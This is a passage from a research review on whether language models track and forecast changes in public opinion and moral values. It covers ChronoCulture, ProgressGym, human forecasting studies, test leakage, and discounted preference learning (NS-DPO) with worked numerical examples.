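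Models also predicted change where there was none. In 30 to 36% of stable pairs, the two predictions differed by more than 0.03. If a developer used Llama-3.3-70B to decide which questions need a new survey, and flagged every pair whose predictions differed by more than that, she would flag about 670 stable pairs and at most 266 of the 322 very strong shifts in the filtered set.

Across all pairs, naming the year in the prompt improved the prediction about as often as it made it worse. But for very strong shifts, naming the older year reduced the error by 0.03 to 0.05 in all six models, while naming the newer year made little difference. Daryani and colleagues likewise found almost no benefit from naming the year of the latest survey, although they note that "now" and a recent year refer to much the same period.

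When opinion was stable or shifted moderately, the models' predictions were more accurate if the researchers used the undated answer for both years. Dated predictions were more accurate only for strong and very strong shifts. A developer who cares mainly about large shifts should therefore still give the model the year, but expect it to understate the change.

### Possible explanations

One possible explanation is that models mostly reflect recent text. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) supports this. It compared models with three rounds of the World Values Survey and found that the models matched contemporary opinion most closely. But ChronoCulture suggests that the effect is small. Undated predictions were closest to the newest survey in 46 to 48% of cases and to the oldest in 37 to 38%. For Llama-3.3-70B, the newest year came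 out ahead only about 5 percentage points more often than expected by chance. *SocioBench* (2025), which tests how well models simulate survey respondents, also found only modest differences in accuracy between older and newer survey rounds. Accuracy was sometimes higher for the older rounds and sometimes for the newer ones.

More recent information does not necessarily help either. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compares five opinion polls with estimates that nine model configurations gave almost daily during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The models predicted how voters in an exit poll would rate the candidates. Every model overestimated Kamala Harris's favourability, by 10 to 40%, and GPT-4o never changed its estimate for Donald Trump. Models with internet access changed their answers more often but had the same bias. The comparison is imperfect because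 an exit poll covers only people who voted, while most of the opinion polls covered a wider group. The models also date from 2024.

None of these studies could inspect the models' training text. A more direct test of recency would compare survey years before and after training ended. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) uses this design with annual surveys of computer security staff from 2017 to 2025.

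A second explanation, which fits the evidence better, is that models apply a generic story of modernisation in which every society gradually becomes more secular and tolerant. This would explain why they tend to get the direction of change right but are poor at timing and fail to reproduce reversals. It may also explain why accuracy varied by topic in ChronoCulture. For strong and very strong shifts in the International Social Survey Programme, the models moved in the right direction in 94% of pairs about family, but in only 45 to 52% of pairs about democracy, inequality and work, where a story of modernisation offers less guidance. On those topics they often did not move at all.

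The generic story cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini's answers contained some information about timing. The shuffle test rearranges periods within a country, so it cannot show whether a model knows which countries changed most. Comparing the path a model gives for one country with the real paths of other countries would test that.

A third possible explanation is bias towards English-language sources. In the World Values Survey part of ChronoCulture, models were about equally accurate for Western countries, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa when opinion was stable (71 to 73% of pairs). For large shifts, they were accurate on both years in 35% of pairs from Western countries, compared with 16% in the Middle East and North Africa and in South and Southeast Asia. The gap was much smaller in the other survey. The amount of text in a language does not seem to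 explain the pattern by itself. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which have plenty of online text, were among the countries that Daryani and colleagues' models placed least accurately, while Iran was the country they placed most accurately.

Liu and colleagues found that prompting in the language of the survey improved the match with a country's opinions in over 82% of cases. They tested this only on the latest survey round, so the finding applies to snapshot alignment. Daryani and colleagues and Saha and colleagues both wrote their prompts in English, so their results don't show whether using other languages would improve change alignment.

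The models may also know more than this way of asking revealed. Both studies asked about each year separately and told the models to return only numbers. Neither asked a model directly how opinion had changed, or let it write out its reasoning first. There is also some evidence that training helps. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023) fine-tuned the small model Alpaca-7B on answers to the US General Social Survey. The resulting model estimated opinion for years in which the survey had not asked a given question, and on one question its estimates closely tracked 16 outside polls from 1992 to 2015. Because it had learned from dated answers to many related questions, its success is weak evidence of what an ordinary chatbot knows, but it does suggest that the failures under simple prompting are not a fixed limit of language models.

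All of this evidence concerns knowledge of the past. The surveys that Daryani and colleagues used end in 2023 and those in ChronoCulture end in 2022, so published results from them may have been in the models' training text. That should have made the task easier, but the models still understated large shifts. It would also make a good score hard to interpret, because a model could achieve high change alignment by memorising survey tables without being able to predict how attitudes will change next. A test of forecasting therefore has to use surveys conducted after the model's training ended.

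## Whether future changes in values can be forecast

History followed only one path, so a method can fit past moral change and still be useless for predicting what comes next. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the first benchmark to test whether alignment methods can anticipate changes in values as well as keep up with them, a goal the researchers call progress alignment. A model trained on today's judgments tends to reinforce those judgments in its users, and the researchers hope that training models to anticipate moral change would help prevent this lock-in.

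### A language model for each century

Surveys of moral attitudes go back only decades, so Qiu and colleagues collected 38 gigabytes of books, newspapers, legal documents and speeches from 1221 to 2022, nearly all in English. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, they took two versions of Meta's language model Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and trained them further on that century's texts. The resulting 18 models stand in for people of the past.

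Each stand-in model answers a questionnaire of 5,104 items. In one, a student who has missed a graded assignment can accept the situation or blame a family tragedy when talking to the professor. Another concerns how to interpret a new discovery about the origin of the universe. The answers produce 19 numbers, one for each value dimension, such as loyalty to one's group. To compare two models, the researchers treat each list of numbers as a direction and take the cosine of the angle between them. The result is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

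This measure gives high scores even to models that disagree, because the numbers reflect likelihoods and so are never negative. If one model has values of 0.6 and 0.4 on two dimensions and another has 0.4 and 0.6, they lean in opposite directions on both, but their similarity is 0.92.

The benchmark's three tasks each move through history one century at a time. In each round, an AI model learns from the preferences of that century's stand-in.

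- Follow measures how similar the AI model is to the stand-in for the current century.
- Predict measures how similar it is to the stand-ins for all nine centuries, with extra weight on later ones.
- Coevolve lets the AI model influence people. The researchers train a simulated person on the next century's answers and then on the AI model's answers, and measure how close the person ends up to later centuries.

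The extra weight in Predict comes from a running maximum. For each century, the researchers take the highest similarity found in that century or any later one, then add up the results. If the similarities for three successive centuries are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, the total is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.5. If they are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, the total is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7, because the best match is with the latest century and so counts for all three.

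Coevolve is an early simulation of lock-in, but it may include only half of the feedback loop between people and AI. In the paper's pseudocode, the AI model learns from the original stand-in for historical people, not from the simulated person whose values it has altered, so its effects on people would never reach it as new preference data.

### Following and extrapolating

Qiu and colleagues tested two families of algorithms. Lifelong algorithms repeat ordinary RLHF or DPO in each round, using the current century's preferences. Extrapolative algorithms first forecast preferences one or more centuries ahead and then train on those. Both families have an iterative variant, which continues from the previous round's model, and an independent variant, which restarts from the original model each round.

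Suppose approval of some practice was 40% in one period, 45% in the next and 52% in the latest. A lifelong algorithm in effect repeats the last value, 52%. Linear extrapolation adds another 7 points, the same as the last change. Quadratic extrapolation adds 9, because the change grew from 5 points to 7 and is projected to grow by the same amount again.

| Method | Calculation | Forecast | Error if the next value is 60 | Error if the next value is 47 |
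|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 52 | 52 | 8 | 5 |
| Linear | 2 × 52 − 45 | 59 | 1 | 12 |
| Quadratic | 3 × 52 − 3 × 45 + 40 | 61 | 1 | 14 |

Extrapolation is much more accurate than assuming no change if the trend continues, but if the trend reverses, the most elaborate method makes the largest error. Elaborate methods also magnify noise. If each past value has a sampling margin of ±3 points, as in a poll of about 1,000 people, a forecast one step ahead has a margin of ±3 points if it repeats the last value, ±7 if it extends a straight line through the last two values, and ±13 if it extends a quadratic curve through the last three. Two steps ahead, the quadratic forecast's margin is ±31 points.

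*ProgressGym* applies these calculations to individual preferences rather than percentages. For each pair of answers, the record is +1 if a century's stand-in preferred the first answer and −1 if it preferred the second. If the extrapolated number is above 1 or below −1, the researchers repeat the pair that many times in training, ignoring the sign, up to a limit of five. Three short histories show the effect.

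| Last three centuries | Repetition | Linear, one step | Quadratic, one step | Quadratic, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1, −1, +1 | +1 | +3 | +5 | +11 |
| −1, +1, +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −5 |

In the second row, extrapolation turns a single reversal into a strong preference for the new answer, although the reversal could be noise. The error is worse in the last row, where people changed their view once and kept the new one. Quadratic extrapolation predicts that they will go back, and two steps ahead it adds five copies of the abandoned preference to the training data. Such errors partly cancel across thousands of pairs, but they occur on exactly the questions where values have shifted.

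Whether the tested algorithm makes this mistake depends on what "order" means, which the paper is inconsistent about. In the definition, an algorithm of order M sets the M-th difference between successive values to zero, so order 1 would repeat the last value and order 2 would be linear. In an appendix theorem, the algorithm instead fits a polynomial of degree M to M + 1 past values, so order 1 is linear and order 2 is quadratic. "Second-order" probably means quadratic, because plain following is order 0 in a footnote, which agrees with the theorem. The first-order algorithm also scored differently from following, though the two would be the same calculation under the definition.

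### What the scores show

The table gives the scores on Predict, where a perfect score is 45 according to the paper. The first-order method forecast one century ahead and the second-order method forecast two.

| | RLHF, iterative | RLHF, independent | DPO, iterative | DPO, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong (following) | 23.3 | 16.8 | 31.7 | 31.3 |
| First-order extrapolation | 5.1 | 27.2 | 31.3 | 31.0 |
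| Second-order extrapolation | 18.1 | 29.5 | 30.1 | 29.8 |

With DPO, following the current century scored higher (31.7) than second-order extrapolation (30.1). With RLHF, extrapolation had the best score, 29.5 against 23.3 for following, but the extrapolation algorithm was independent and the following algorithm was iterative. Among the iterative RLHF algorithms, following scored 23.3 and extrapolation 18.1.

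The RLHF scores may have little to do with forecasting, because repeated training sometimes damaged a model so badly that it stopped following instructions, and the researchers scored those rounds as zero. On Follow, iterative first-order extrapolation with RLHF scored a total of 0.6 out of a possible 8. DPO models averaged more than 0.8 per round, so most of the eight RLHF rounds must have failed or nearly failed. On Predict, the best RLHF score is also lower than the worst DPO score.

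For all six DPO algorithms, the Predict score is 4.5 to 4.6 times the Follow score, and the two tasks rank the algorithms in almost the same order. Predict therefore measured little that Follow had not, at least for these algorithms. This would happen if the nine stand-ins had similar values, because a model close to one of them would then be close to them all.

In Coevolve, second-order extrapolation with DPO scored highest at 38.96, compared with 38.65 for following with RLHF and 36.65 for following with DPO. Both attempts to combine extrapolation with RLHF broke the model. The paper reports one score per combination and no estimate of chance variation, so the 0.3-point lead over following with RLHF is not evidence that extrapolation helps.

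Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and "far from conclusive". They ran the experiments only on the 8-billion-parameter models. They also acknowledge that the stand-ins reflect historical values only to a limited extent, that the texts are mostly in English, and that the mix of sources changes from century to century. The stand-ins for all nine centuries gave very similar answers to questions about moral foundations. The researchers suggest that basic morality has been stable, but the answers would also be similar if training had failed to instil historical values.

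Extrapolation also can't produce new moral ideas. It can strengthen or reverse an answer to an existing question, but it can't add a question that nobody in the data has asked. Qiu and colleagues regard new concepts as a main driver of past moral progress. Slides for *ProgressGym*, a project by Peking University's PKU-Alignment group, list this limitation as an unsolved challenge, along with predicting change instead of only explaining it afterwards.

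Later work has mostly adopted the idea rather than tested it. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) includes predicting moral progress in a broad proposal for aligning very capable AI. Cai and colleagues took their outline of adaptation to evolving values from *ProgressGym*. Neither work shows that a model can forecast a shift in values that has not yet happened.

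### Whether later values are better

Predict and Coevolve give higher scores to algorithms whose values are closer to those of later centuries, and Qiu and colleagues call these scores a measure of progress. An algorithm that anticipated a moral decline would therefore score higher than one that kept an older, better view. Qiu and colleagues reply that their approach is strictly value-neutral because it assumes nothing in advance about the direction of progress.

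The reply is partly right, since nothing in the scoring formula favours, for example, tolerance over piety. But the formula does favour whatever came later, and a definition in the appendix calls one answer option "progressively-inclined". Qiu is less neutral in a funding appeal, *Moral Progress in AI to Prevent Premature Value Lock-in*, writing that human values "have undergone huge, continual progress over the past millennium". This doesn't matter if the scores only measure forecasting, but it matters a great deal if a developer trains a model to act on the forecast. The model would then pursue values that nobody holds yet, on the assumption that people will be right to adopt them.

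Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, explains why the historical record seems to support that assumption. People who accept their own society's values will judge earlier societies to be further from the truth, whatever those values are. He contrasts a random walk, in which values change with no lasting direction, with a moral arc, in which societies with different starting points tend to move towards certain values and then stay near them. He proposes to test this with a survey of many cultures over centuries.

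The two theories also imply different forecasts. If values follow a pure random walk, the best forecast is that they will stay as they are. If societies are drawn towards certain values, a forecaster who knew those values could do better. But the success of such a forecast would not show that the values are morally right, since economic growth or the self-interest of powerful groups could also draw societies towards them.

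### How well social scientists forecast change

Human experts have also struggled to forecast better than simple rules. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) reports two forecasting tournaments that covered political ideology and polarisation, life satisfaction, mood on social media, and gender and racial bias. Teams received data on past trends and made monthly forecasts for a year. In the first tournament, 86 teams submitted 359 forecasts. The second began six months later and drew 546 forecasts from 120 teams, and earlier participants could update their forecasts.

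On average, the social scientists' forecasts were no more accurate than historical averages, random walks, linear trends or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. The scientists did better if they had expertise in the subject, worked across disciplines, used simpler models and based their predictions on past data. PsyPost (2023) describes a parallel project on psychologists' predictions, which did not look at group forecasts or formal modelling. A researcher on that project called the results of the tournaments "similarly disappointing".

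These tournaments provide only limited evidence about large shifts. Most attitudes barely move in a year, so a forecast of no change is hard to beat even for someone who understands the long-term trend. The tournaments also began in 2020, when the pandemic made past data a less reliable guide.

Forecasts over longer periods might work better if they use a theory of why opinion changes. *The connection between moral positions and moral arguments drives opinion change* (Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues, 2019) proposes that a position gains support when arguments about harm and fairness favour it more than the opposing position. Liberals and conservatives both accept such arguments, whereas mainly conservatives accept arguments from authority or purity. Support should therefore rise in both groups, and fastest for the positions that these arguments favour most strongly over their opposites.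 Strimling and colleagues found this pattern in 44 years of American polling on 74 moral issues, and the theory offers an explanation for the rapid change in opinion on gay rights.

Unlike extrapolation, this theory could in principle predict a shift before any trend appears. But the researchers had recent respondents judge which arguments supported each position. After decades of campaigning, people may more easily think of fairness arguments for gay marriage than they would have in 1975. Some of that position's apparent advantage could therefore be a result of the change it is supposed to explain.

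### How well people forecast their own change

People seem to underestimate how much their values and tastes will change, which is a reason to distrust the answer when an assistant asks a user how her preferences will change. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports surveys of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and tastes. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, while others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. At every age, people reported more past change than people ten years younger predicted for the same decade of life. People were also willing to pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now.

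*Cultural Differences in Susceptibility to the End of History Illusion* (Haas and Omura, 2022) compared Americans and Japanese people on life satisfaction and personality. The gap between reported past change and predicted future change was larger among Americans. Americans also remembered the past more negatively, which suggests that part of the gap comes from memory rather than prediction.

The original comparison also has weaknesses. The people who predicted and those who looked back were mostly different people, from different generations. Memory can exaggerate past change. A person may also expect to change without knowing in which direction. If she thinks she is equally likely to move two points up or down on a scale, her best single guess is her present position, which implies no change even though she is certain to move. Quoidbach and colleagues compared the personality results with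 a panel of people interviewed twice about ten years apart, and predicted change was still too small. But the change measured in that panel would also include random variation between the two interviews.

A developer could avoid some of these problems by asking users for probabilities. An assistant might ask many users how likely they are to want the same default in five years, then compare their answers with what they later choose. If people are consistently overconfident, the developer can correct for it.

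### Hidden preferences and sudden shifts

Some shifts are hard to foresee because people conceal what they want. When it is risky to express a preference, people may publicly support what they privately oppose, which Kuran (1991) calls preference falsification. In *Now Out of Never*, he uses this to explain why the fall of communist governments in Eastern Europe in 1989 surprised almost everyone. He cites a survey in which 76% of East Germans said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

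In his model, each person has a threshold, the amount of open opposition needed before she will join it. Suppose all ten people in a town privately want a change. Their thresholds, counted as the number of others already speaking out, are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first person speaks out regardless. Everyone else needs at least two others, so opposition stays at one person in ten.

Now suppose that a small personal experience lowers the second person's threshold from 2 to 1. She joins the first person, which is enough for the third to join, then the fourth, until all ten are speaking out. In another town, the thresholds are 0, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The same experience there brings out the second person but no one else. A public poll would have found 10% support in both towns before the change. Afterwards it would find 100% in the first town and 20% in the second, though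 nobody's private wishes had changed.

Past polls would not have helped a forecaster tell the towns apart. She would need to know people's thresholds, which they may not know themselves. She can therefore use Kuran's theory to recognize that a situation is fragile, but not to predict when a shift will happen. Because thresholds are hard to know, the theory is also hard to refute. Someone can explain almost any surprise afterwards by assuming suitable thresholds.

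Not every large shift works this way. Support for same-sex marriage rose steadily, by about 1.8 points a year, which does not look like a cascade. *Are Survey Respondents Lying about Their Support for Same-Sex Marriage?* (Lax, Phillips and Stollwerk 2016) looked for hidden views in a 2013 survey using a list experiment, which asks two groups how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Only one group's list includes the sensitive statement, so the difference between the groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with it. The paper found no overall sign that ordinary polls were misstating support. Public support was already high by 2013, however, so this is weak evidence about hidden support in the 1990s.

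Annotators who expect their employer or colleagues to see their answers may conceal unpopular preferences. A reward model trained on those answers would learn the preferences annotators stated, and a later sudden change in the comparisons could mean that people had become more willing to be honest. Collecting judgments anonymously would reveal some of the hidden preferences earlier.

### Language models as forecasters of opinion

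Language models might use information that neither trend lines nor small groups of experts can. Parikh and colleagues suggest that news and online discussion could contain signs of a shift before any survey covers it, and that models with internet access could in theory track opinion as events unfold. In their study of the 2024 election, however, internet access made the estimates more changeable without removing their bias.

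More recent studies are more encouraging about how well models can estimate current opinion, but they do not test forecasts of change. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) tested how well four models could estimate how much people in different countries think others support climate action. The researchers questioned the models between November 2025 and January 2026, but the results they asked for had been public since early 2024. According to the developers, GPT-4o mini's training data ended in October 2023, but the other three models' data ended between July 2024 and January 2025 and so could have included the answers.

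The researchers acknowledge this and look for signs of memorisation. A model that had memorised the survey should give nearly exact figures for each country, whereas the estimates of a model that was making inferences should change sensibly when the researchers remove or alter information in the prompt. Such checks can make simple copying a less likely explanation, but they can't rule out a mixture, in which a model was trained on summaries of the survey and infers the rest. Even GPT-4o mini, which probably was not trained on the published results, was estimating opinion from a period that its training text already covered.

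*Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to cleanly separating test data from training data. It uses language models to fill in missing survey answers, and some of the interviews took place after the stated training cutoff of one model, gpt-oss-120b (June 2024). The later data include a German election survey from February to April 2025 and 254,773 American health interviews from July 2024 onwards. But filling in one person's missing answer is easier than forecasting a shift in the population, because the other answers in the survey already contain information about the new period.

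There is some evidence that models can estimate opinions they have not seen, but much less evidence about whether they can predict which opinions will change. A good result on the first task would not settle the second, because when opinion is stable, a model can estimate this year's answers accurately by repeating last year's.

### Why back-tests leak and what a clean test needs

The quickest way to test a forecaster is a back-test, in which researchers ask it to predict something that has already happened, using only information from before the event. People can't fully do this, because they can't forget the outcome. A language model can't either if its training text covers the later period, because telling it to answer as if the year were 2005 doesn't remove what it learned about 2015.

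In *ProgressGym*, the language models that stand in for people of past centuries are versions of Llama 3, which had learned from modern text before Qiu and colleagues trained it on any historical writing. They also used Mistral-7B, another modern model, to clean the old texts and translate them into modern English. When asked about the relation between God and the king, the 13th-century stand-in gave a detached overview of what people believe "in many monarchies", which sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than a medieval king's subject. If every stand-in retains modern values, an AI model that learns from an early century also receives information about later ones.

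Information can leak through the choice of questions too. A researcher who selects famous moral changes knows which issues became important, and a model can infer from the selection alone that something probably changed. Researchers who try many prompts or algorithms and report the best have also used the outcome to choose their method. In the German part of *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, the researchers used the same ten questions in 2021 and 2025 and ranked the candidate questions on the 2021 data alone, which is one precaution against such leakage.

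Training cutoffs are uncertain because developers do not always publish them, and a model's effective cutoff can differ from the stated one. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* therefore also compares each dataset's publication date with each model's release date. The German data from 2025 became available in June 2025, a month before the release of one of the Qwen models tested, which has no documented cutoff. Only the American health data, published in August 2025, are certain to be absent from that model's training data. Even then, a model could have learned about the period from news reports or other polls.

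The surest protection is to record the forecasts before anyone collects the answers. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* did this for the theory about moral arguments. It registered forecasts for 102 issues in the next General Social Survey, and the rule for scoring them. The theory would succeed if its forecasts had a lower average squared error than a benchmark. Squaring penalises large misses heavily, so two errors of 3 points give an average squared error of 9, while errors of 1 and 5 points give 13. For the 97 issues with usable histories, the researchers also planned to compare the forecasts with a simple continuation of past trends.

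Registering a forecast in advance does not protect it against changes in the survey. The pandemic delayed the 2020 survey until 2021 and forced a move from mainly face-to-face interviews to mainly online questionnaires. Some people answer sensitive questions differently when no interviewer is present, so the change in method could make a forecast appear wrong or correct.

A clean test of a language model would need a frozen copy without internet access and forecasts, registered in advance, of both the likely survey answers and the chance of a large shift. The survey should include many questions whose answers are unlikely to change, so that a model can't score well by always predicting change. The forecasts should have to be more accurate than assuming the latest survey result will hold, extending the current trend, or estimating the effect of generational replacement. Comparing the model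 with a version that has internet access would show how much recent news contributes.

Such a test would have to be large. In ChronoCulture, the benchmark of survey answers from 72 countries, fewer than 4% of the pairs of surveys showed a very strong shift. At that rate, researchers would need about 530 pairs to include 20 very strong shifts, and the two surveys in a pair are often years apart. A forecaster who never predicted a very strong shift would be right more than 96% of the time but would miss all of them. The results should therefore show separately how many large shifts the model caught and how many of its warnings were false.

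It would also have to last a long time. The median American attitude in Rosenfeld's collection moved by 0.24 points a year, or about half a point in two years. The difference between two polls of 2,500 people has a margin of error of nearly ±3 points, so most real changes over two years would be too small to detect on individual questions. The change in support for same-sex marriage, at its usual pace, would just exceed the margin. Many more changes would be detectable over ten years, but the model would be out of use long before then.

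Researchers could test forecasts without waiting decades by training a model from scratch only on text from before a chosen date, then comparing its predictions with what happened afterward. They would have to remove misdated documents and any introductions or corrections added later. They would also have far less text than developers use for current models, so a failure might mean only that the model was weak. A success would be much more informative, particularly if the model predicted a reversal or identified one of the few attitudes that would change greatly.

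## Learning from preference data that has gone out of date

A developer who can't forecast a shift can still try to keep up with it, but her data will usually contain comparisons from before and after the change. Suppose 80% of annotators used to prefer answer A to answer B, and ten months ago the figure fell to 20%. If she has collected the same number of comparisons every month for 100 months, 74% of them favour A. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a reward gap of +1.05 in favour of A, when the correct gap today is −1.39. RLHF and DPO ignore dates, so both would treat the 26% of choices for B as random disagreement.

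### A reward that depends on time

The dynamic Bradley-Terry model adds a date to the formula:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A, t) − r(B, t)))

Statisticians have used models of this kind for sports tournaments, where a team's strength changes over time. In these models, two comparisons from different dates can conflict without either being a mistake. But if the reward can differ at every date, there is too little data to estimate it for each one. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates only the present reward function and gives older comparisons less weight. The paper derives this method, non-stationary direct preference optimization (NS-DPO), from DPO in three steps.

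The first step sets the weights. Ordinary fitting adds up a penalty for each comparison, −log P, which is large when the model gave the annotator's actual choice a low probability. NS-DPO multiplies each penalty by γ^age, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 and age counts the time steps since the newest training data:

loss = Σ −γ^age × log σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here A is the answer the annotator preferred, r is the present reward, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the Bradley-Terry curve.

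The second step expresses the reward through the language model itself. RLHF looks for the model π that earns the most reward, minus a penalty of strength τ for moving away from the starting model π_ref. For the best such model,

r(A) = τ log[π(A) / π_ref(A)] + τ log Z

where Z depends on the prompt but not on the answer. The third step substitutes this into the loss. Both answers share the same prompt, so Z cancels:

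loss = Σ −γ^age × log σ(τ log[π(A) / π_ref(A)] − τ log[π(B) / π_ref(B)])

With γ equal to 1, this is ordinary DPO.

DPO tends to learn most from the comparisons the model gets wrong, and once the model has learned the new preference, those are the outdated ones. The discount on older comparisons has to offset this. If the model's reward gap is 2 in favour of the new answer, an old comparison that contradicts it has about seven times as much influence on the next update as a new comparison that agrees. With γ at 0.95, the old comparison must be 39 steps old before the discount cancels this difference.

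### How quickly old comparisons lose their influence

Suppose a developer has a long history with equal data in every step, and preferences suddenly reverse. After k steps, data collected since the reversal has 1 − γ^k of the total weight. Faster forgetting reduces the effective sample, which is the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give an equally precise estimate. The effective sample is (1 + γ) / (1 − γ) steps' worth of data. The last column of the table uses the earlier example, in which support for A fell from 80% to 20%.

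| γ | Weight on the new preference after 10 steps | Steps until that weight passes half | Effective sample, in steps | Estimated support for A after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10% | 69 | 199 | 74% |
| 0.95 | 40% | 14 | 39 | 56% |
| 0.90 | 65% | 7 | 19 | 41% |
| 0.80 | 89% | 4 | 9 | 26% |

Ten steps after the reversal, a model trained with γ at 0.95 would still favour A. At 0.8 it would favour B, but its estimates would be noisier. With 20 comparisons per step, the margin of error on an evenly divided question is ±3.5 percentage points at 0.95 and ±7.3 at 0.8. The right γ also depends on the length of a step. At 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in 13.5 steps, which is more than a year if each step is a month, or about three months if each is a week.

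NS-DPO adapts to changes in preferences only after they appear in the data. Its weighted data have an average age of γ / (1 − γ) steps, and when preferences drift steadily, the estimate lags by that age multiplied by the rate of change. Support for same-sex marriage grew by about 1.8 points a year. With monthly steps, setting γ to 0.95 would give an average age of 19 months and an estimate nearly 3 points too low, while setting it to 0.8 would make the estimate 0.6 points too low. The extrapolating algorithms in *ProgressGym* try to estimate ahead of the trend, which NS-DPO can't do at any value of γ. On the other hand, a weighted average of past preferences never predicts a level of support that people have not yet reached.

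A sliding window is a simpler alternative that gives full weight to the most recent steps and none to the rest. A window of 39 steps has the same effective sample size as discounting with γ = 0.95, but it adapts more slowly at first. Ten steps after a reversal, it puts only 26% of its weight on the new preference, and it takes 20 steps to pass half. After 39 steps, however, it gives the old preference no weight, while discounting still gives it 14%.

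Restarting means discarding all earlier data, either at fixed intervals or when a detection test raises an alarm. A restart just after a real shift removes all the outdated comparisons but leaves very few to learn from, and a restart after a false alarm throws away good data. Discounting older data needs no alarm, which helps when the date of the shift is unknown.

All three methods can treat a temporary spike as a lasting shift, and those that adapt fastest are the most vulnerable. With γ at 0.8, the latest step has 20% of the total weight, compared with 1% under ordinary DPO with 100 steps of data. An unrepresentative group of annotators, or people who submit feedback in bad faith, could therefore have a large effect quickly.

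### What the theory guarantees

Son and colleagues assume that the total amount of change stays within a known limit, called the variation budget, but they do not assume any particular pattern of change. A list of parameters describes the best model at each step, and the distances between successive lists must add up to no more than the budget, B. In one of their tests, eight parameters turn gradually from (1, 0, 1, 0, …) to (0, 1, 0, 1, …), and the distances add up to 3.14. A single jump between the same two points would use 2.83, so a budget of 3.14 permits either the gradual turn or the jump.

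The main result is an upper bound on regret, the expected reward lost by using the trained model instead of the best model for present preferences. The bound grows with the number of parameters and the square root of the total drift, and falls with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. When preferences never change, standard methods can halve their bound with four times as many.

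The theorem also gives a recommended discount, γ = 1 − √(B / (dT)), where d is the number of parameters and T the number of time steps. For the eight-parameter test, the formula gives about 0.94. A developer with real data would have to guess B.

The guarantee covers only models that score answers by a weighted sum of fixed features, a much simpler setting than fine-tuning a whole language model. It also requires data from every step. If preferences keep changing at a constant rate, the total drift grows along with the data, so collecting more comparisons eventually stops shrinking the bound.

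### Tests with simulated drift

The experiments measured reward accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the trained model implicitly gives a higher reward to the answer people currently prefer. Guessing would score 50%. All but the small synthetic test used Llama-2-7b-chat, a chatbot from 2023, and compared NS-DPO with ordinary DPO. Some also included IPO, a related method that, like DPO, ignores dates.

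| Data | Simulated change over 100 steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, eight parameters | Gradual, between steps 33 and 67 | NS-DPO above 80% for γ from 0.5 to 0.97; DPO worst |
| Survey answers on global issues | Gradual, from American opinion to German, Japanese or Brazilian | NS-DPO above 60%; methods that ignore time about 55% |
| UltraFeedback (general chatbot answers) | Sudden switch from one reward model to another at step 51, 66 or 81 | NS-DPO above 50%, and up to about 20 points ahead |
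| Helpful-harmless conversations | Sudden switch from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety | NS-DPO ahead, by more when the switch was recent |
| Helpful-harmless conversations | Gradual version of the same change | NS-DPO more than 10 points ahead |
| UltraFeedback | None | NS-DPO and DPO about equal |

The synthetic test also included a sliding window. The best window was 33 steps, about the length of the final stable period. It matched NS-DPO's accuracy but needed more training. Larger windows included conflicting data and did worse.

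In another comparison, Son and colleagues added the time step to each prompt, so that ordinary DPO could in principle learn a different preference for each date. This made no meaningful difference on the survey data. The test is weak, because a step number means nothing outside the dataset and the test step was absent from the training data. Real calendar dates might work better, although language models also made little use of dates when researchers asked them about past surveys.

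NS-DPO improved most on DPO when the shift was extreme. When preferences switched at step 81 and 95% of pairs reversed, 76% of the training labels contradicted the preferences in the test. A discount of 0.95 cuts the old labels' share of the total weight from 80% to about 35%, so the improvement is unsurprising. Son and colleagues report that the two methods performed alike when 70% or fewer of the pairs changed. Real shifts are usually much smaller, as Rosenfeld's collection of American attitudes shows.

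Some of the tests also gave NS-DPO information that a developer wouldn't have. For the sudden switch in the helpful-harmless data, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the known date of the change, using a rule that leaves less than 1% of the weight on older labels. They assigned comparisons to time steps themselves, and did so at random in the two chatbot datasets. In practice, a developer needs comparisons with recorded dates, and the questions people ask change along with their preferences.

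### What real dated judgments show

Votes on Chatbot Arena provide better evidence about how real preferences go out of date. Visitors to the website compare answers from two unnamed language models, then choose one, declare a tie or vote that both are bad. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed.

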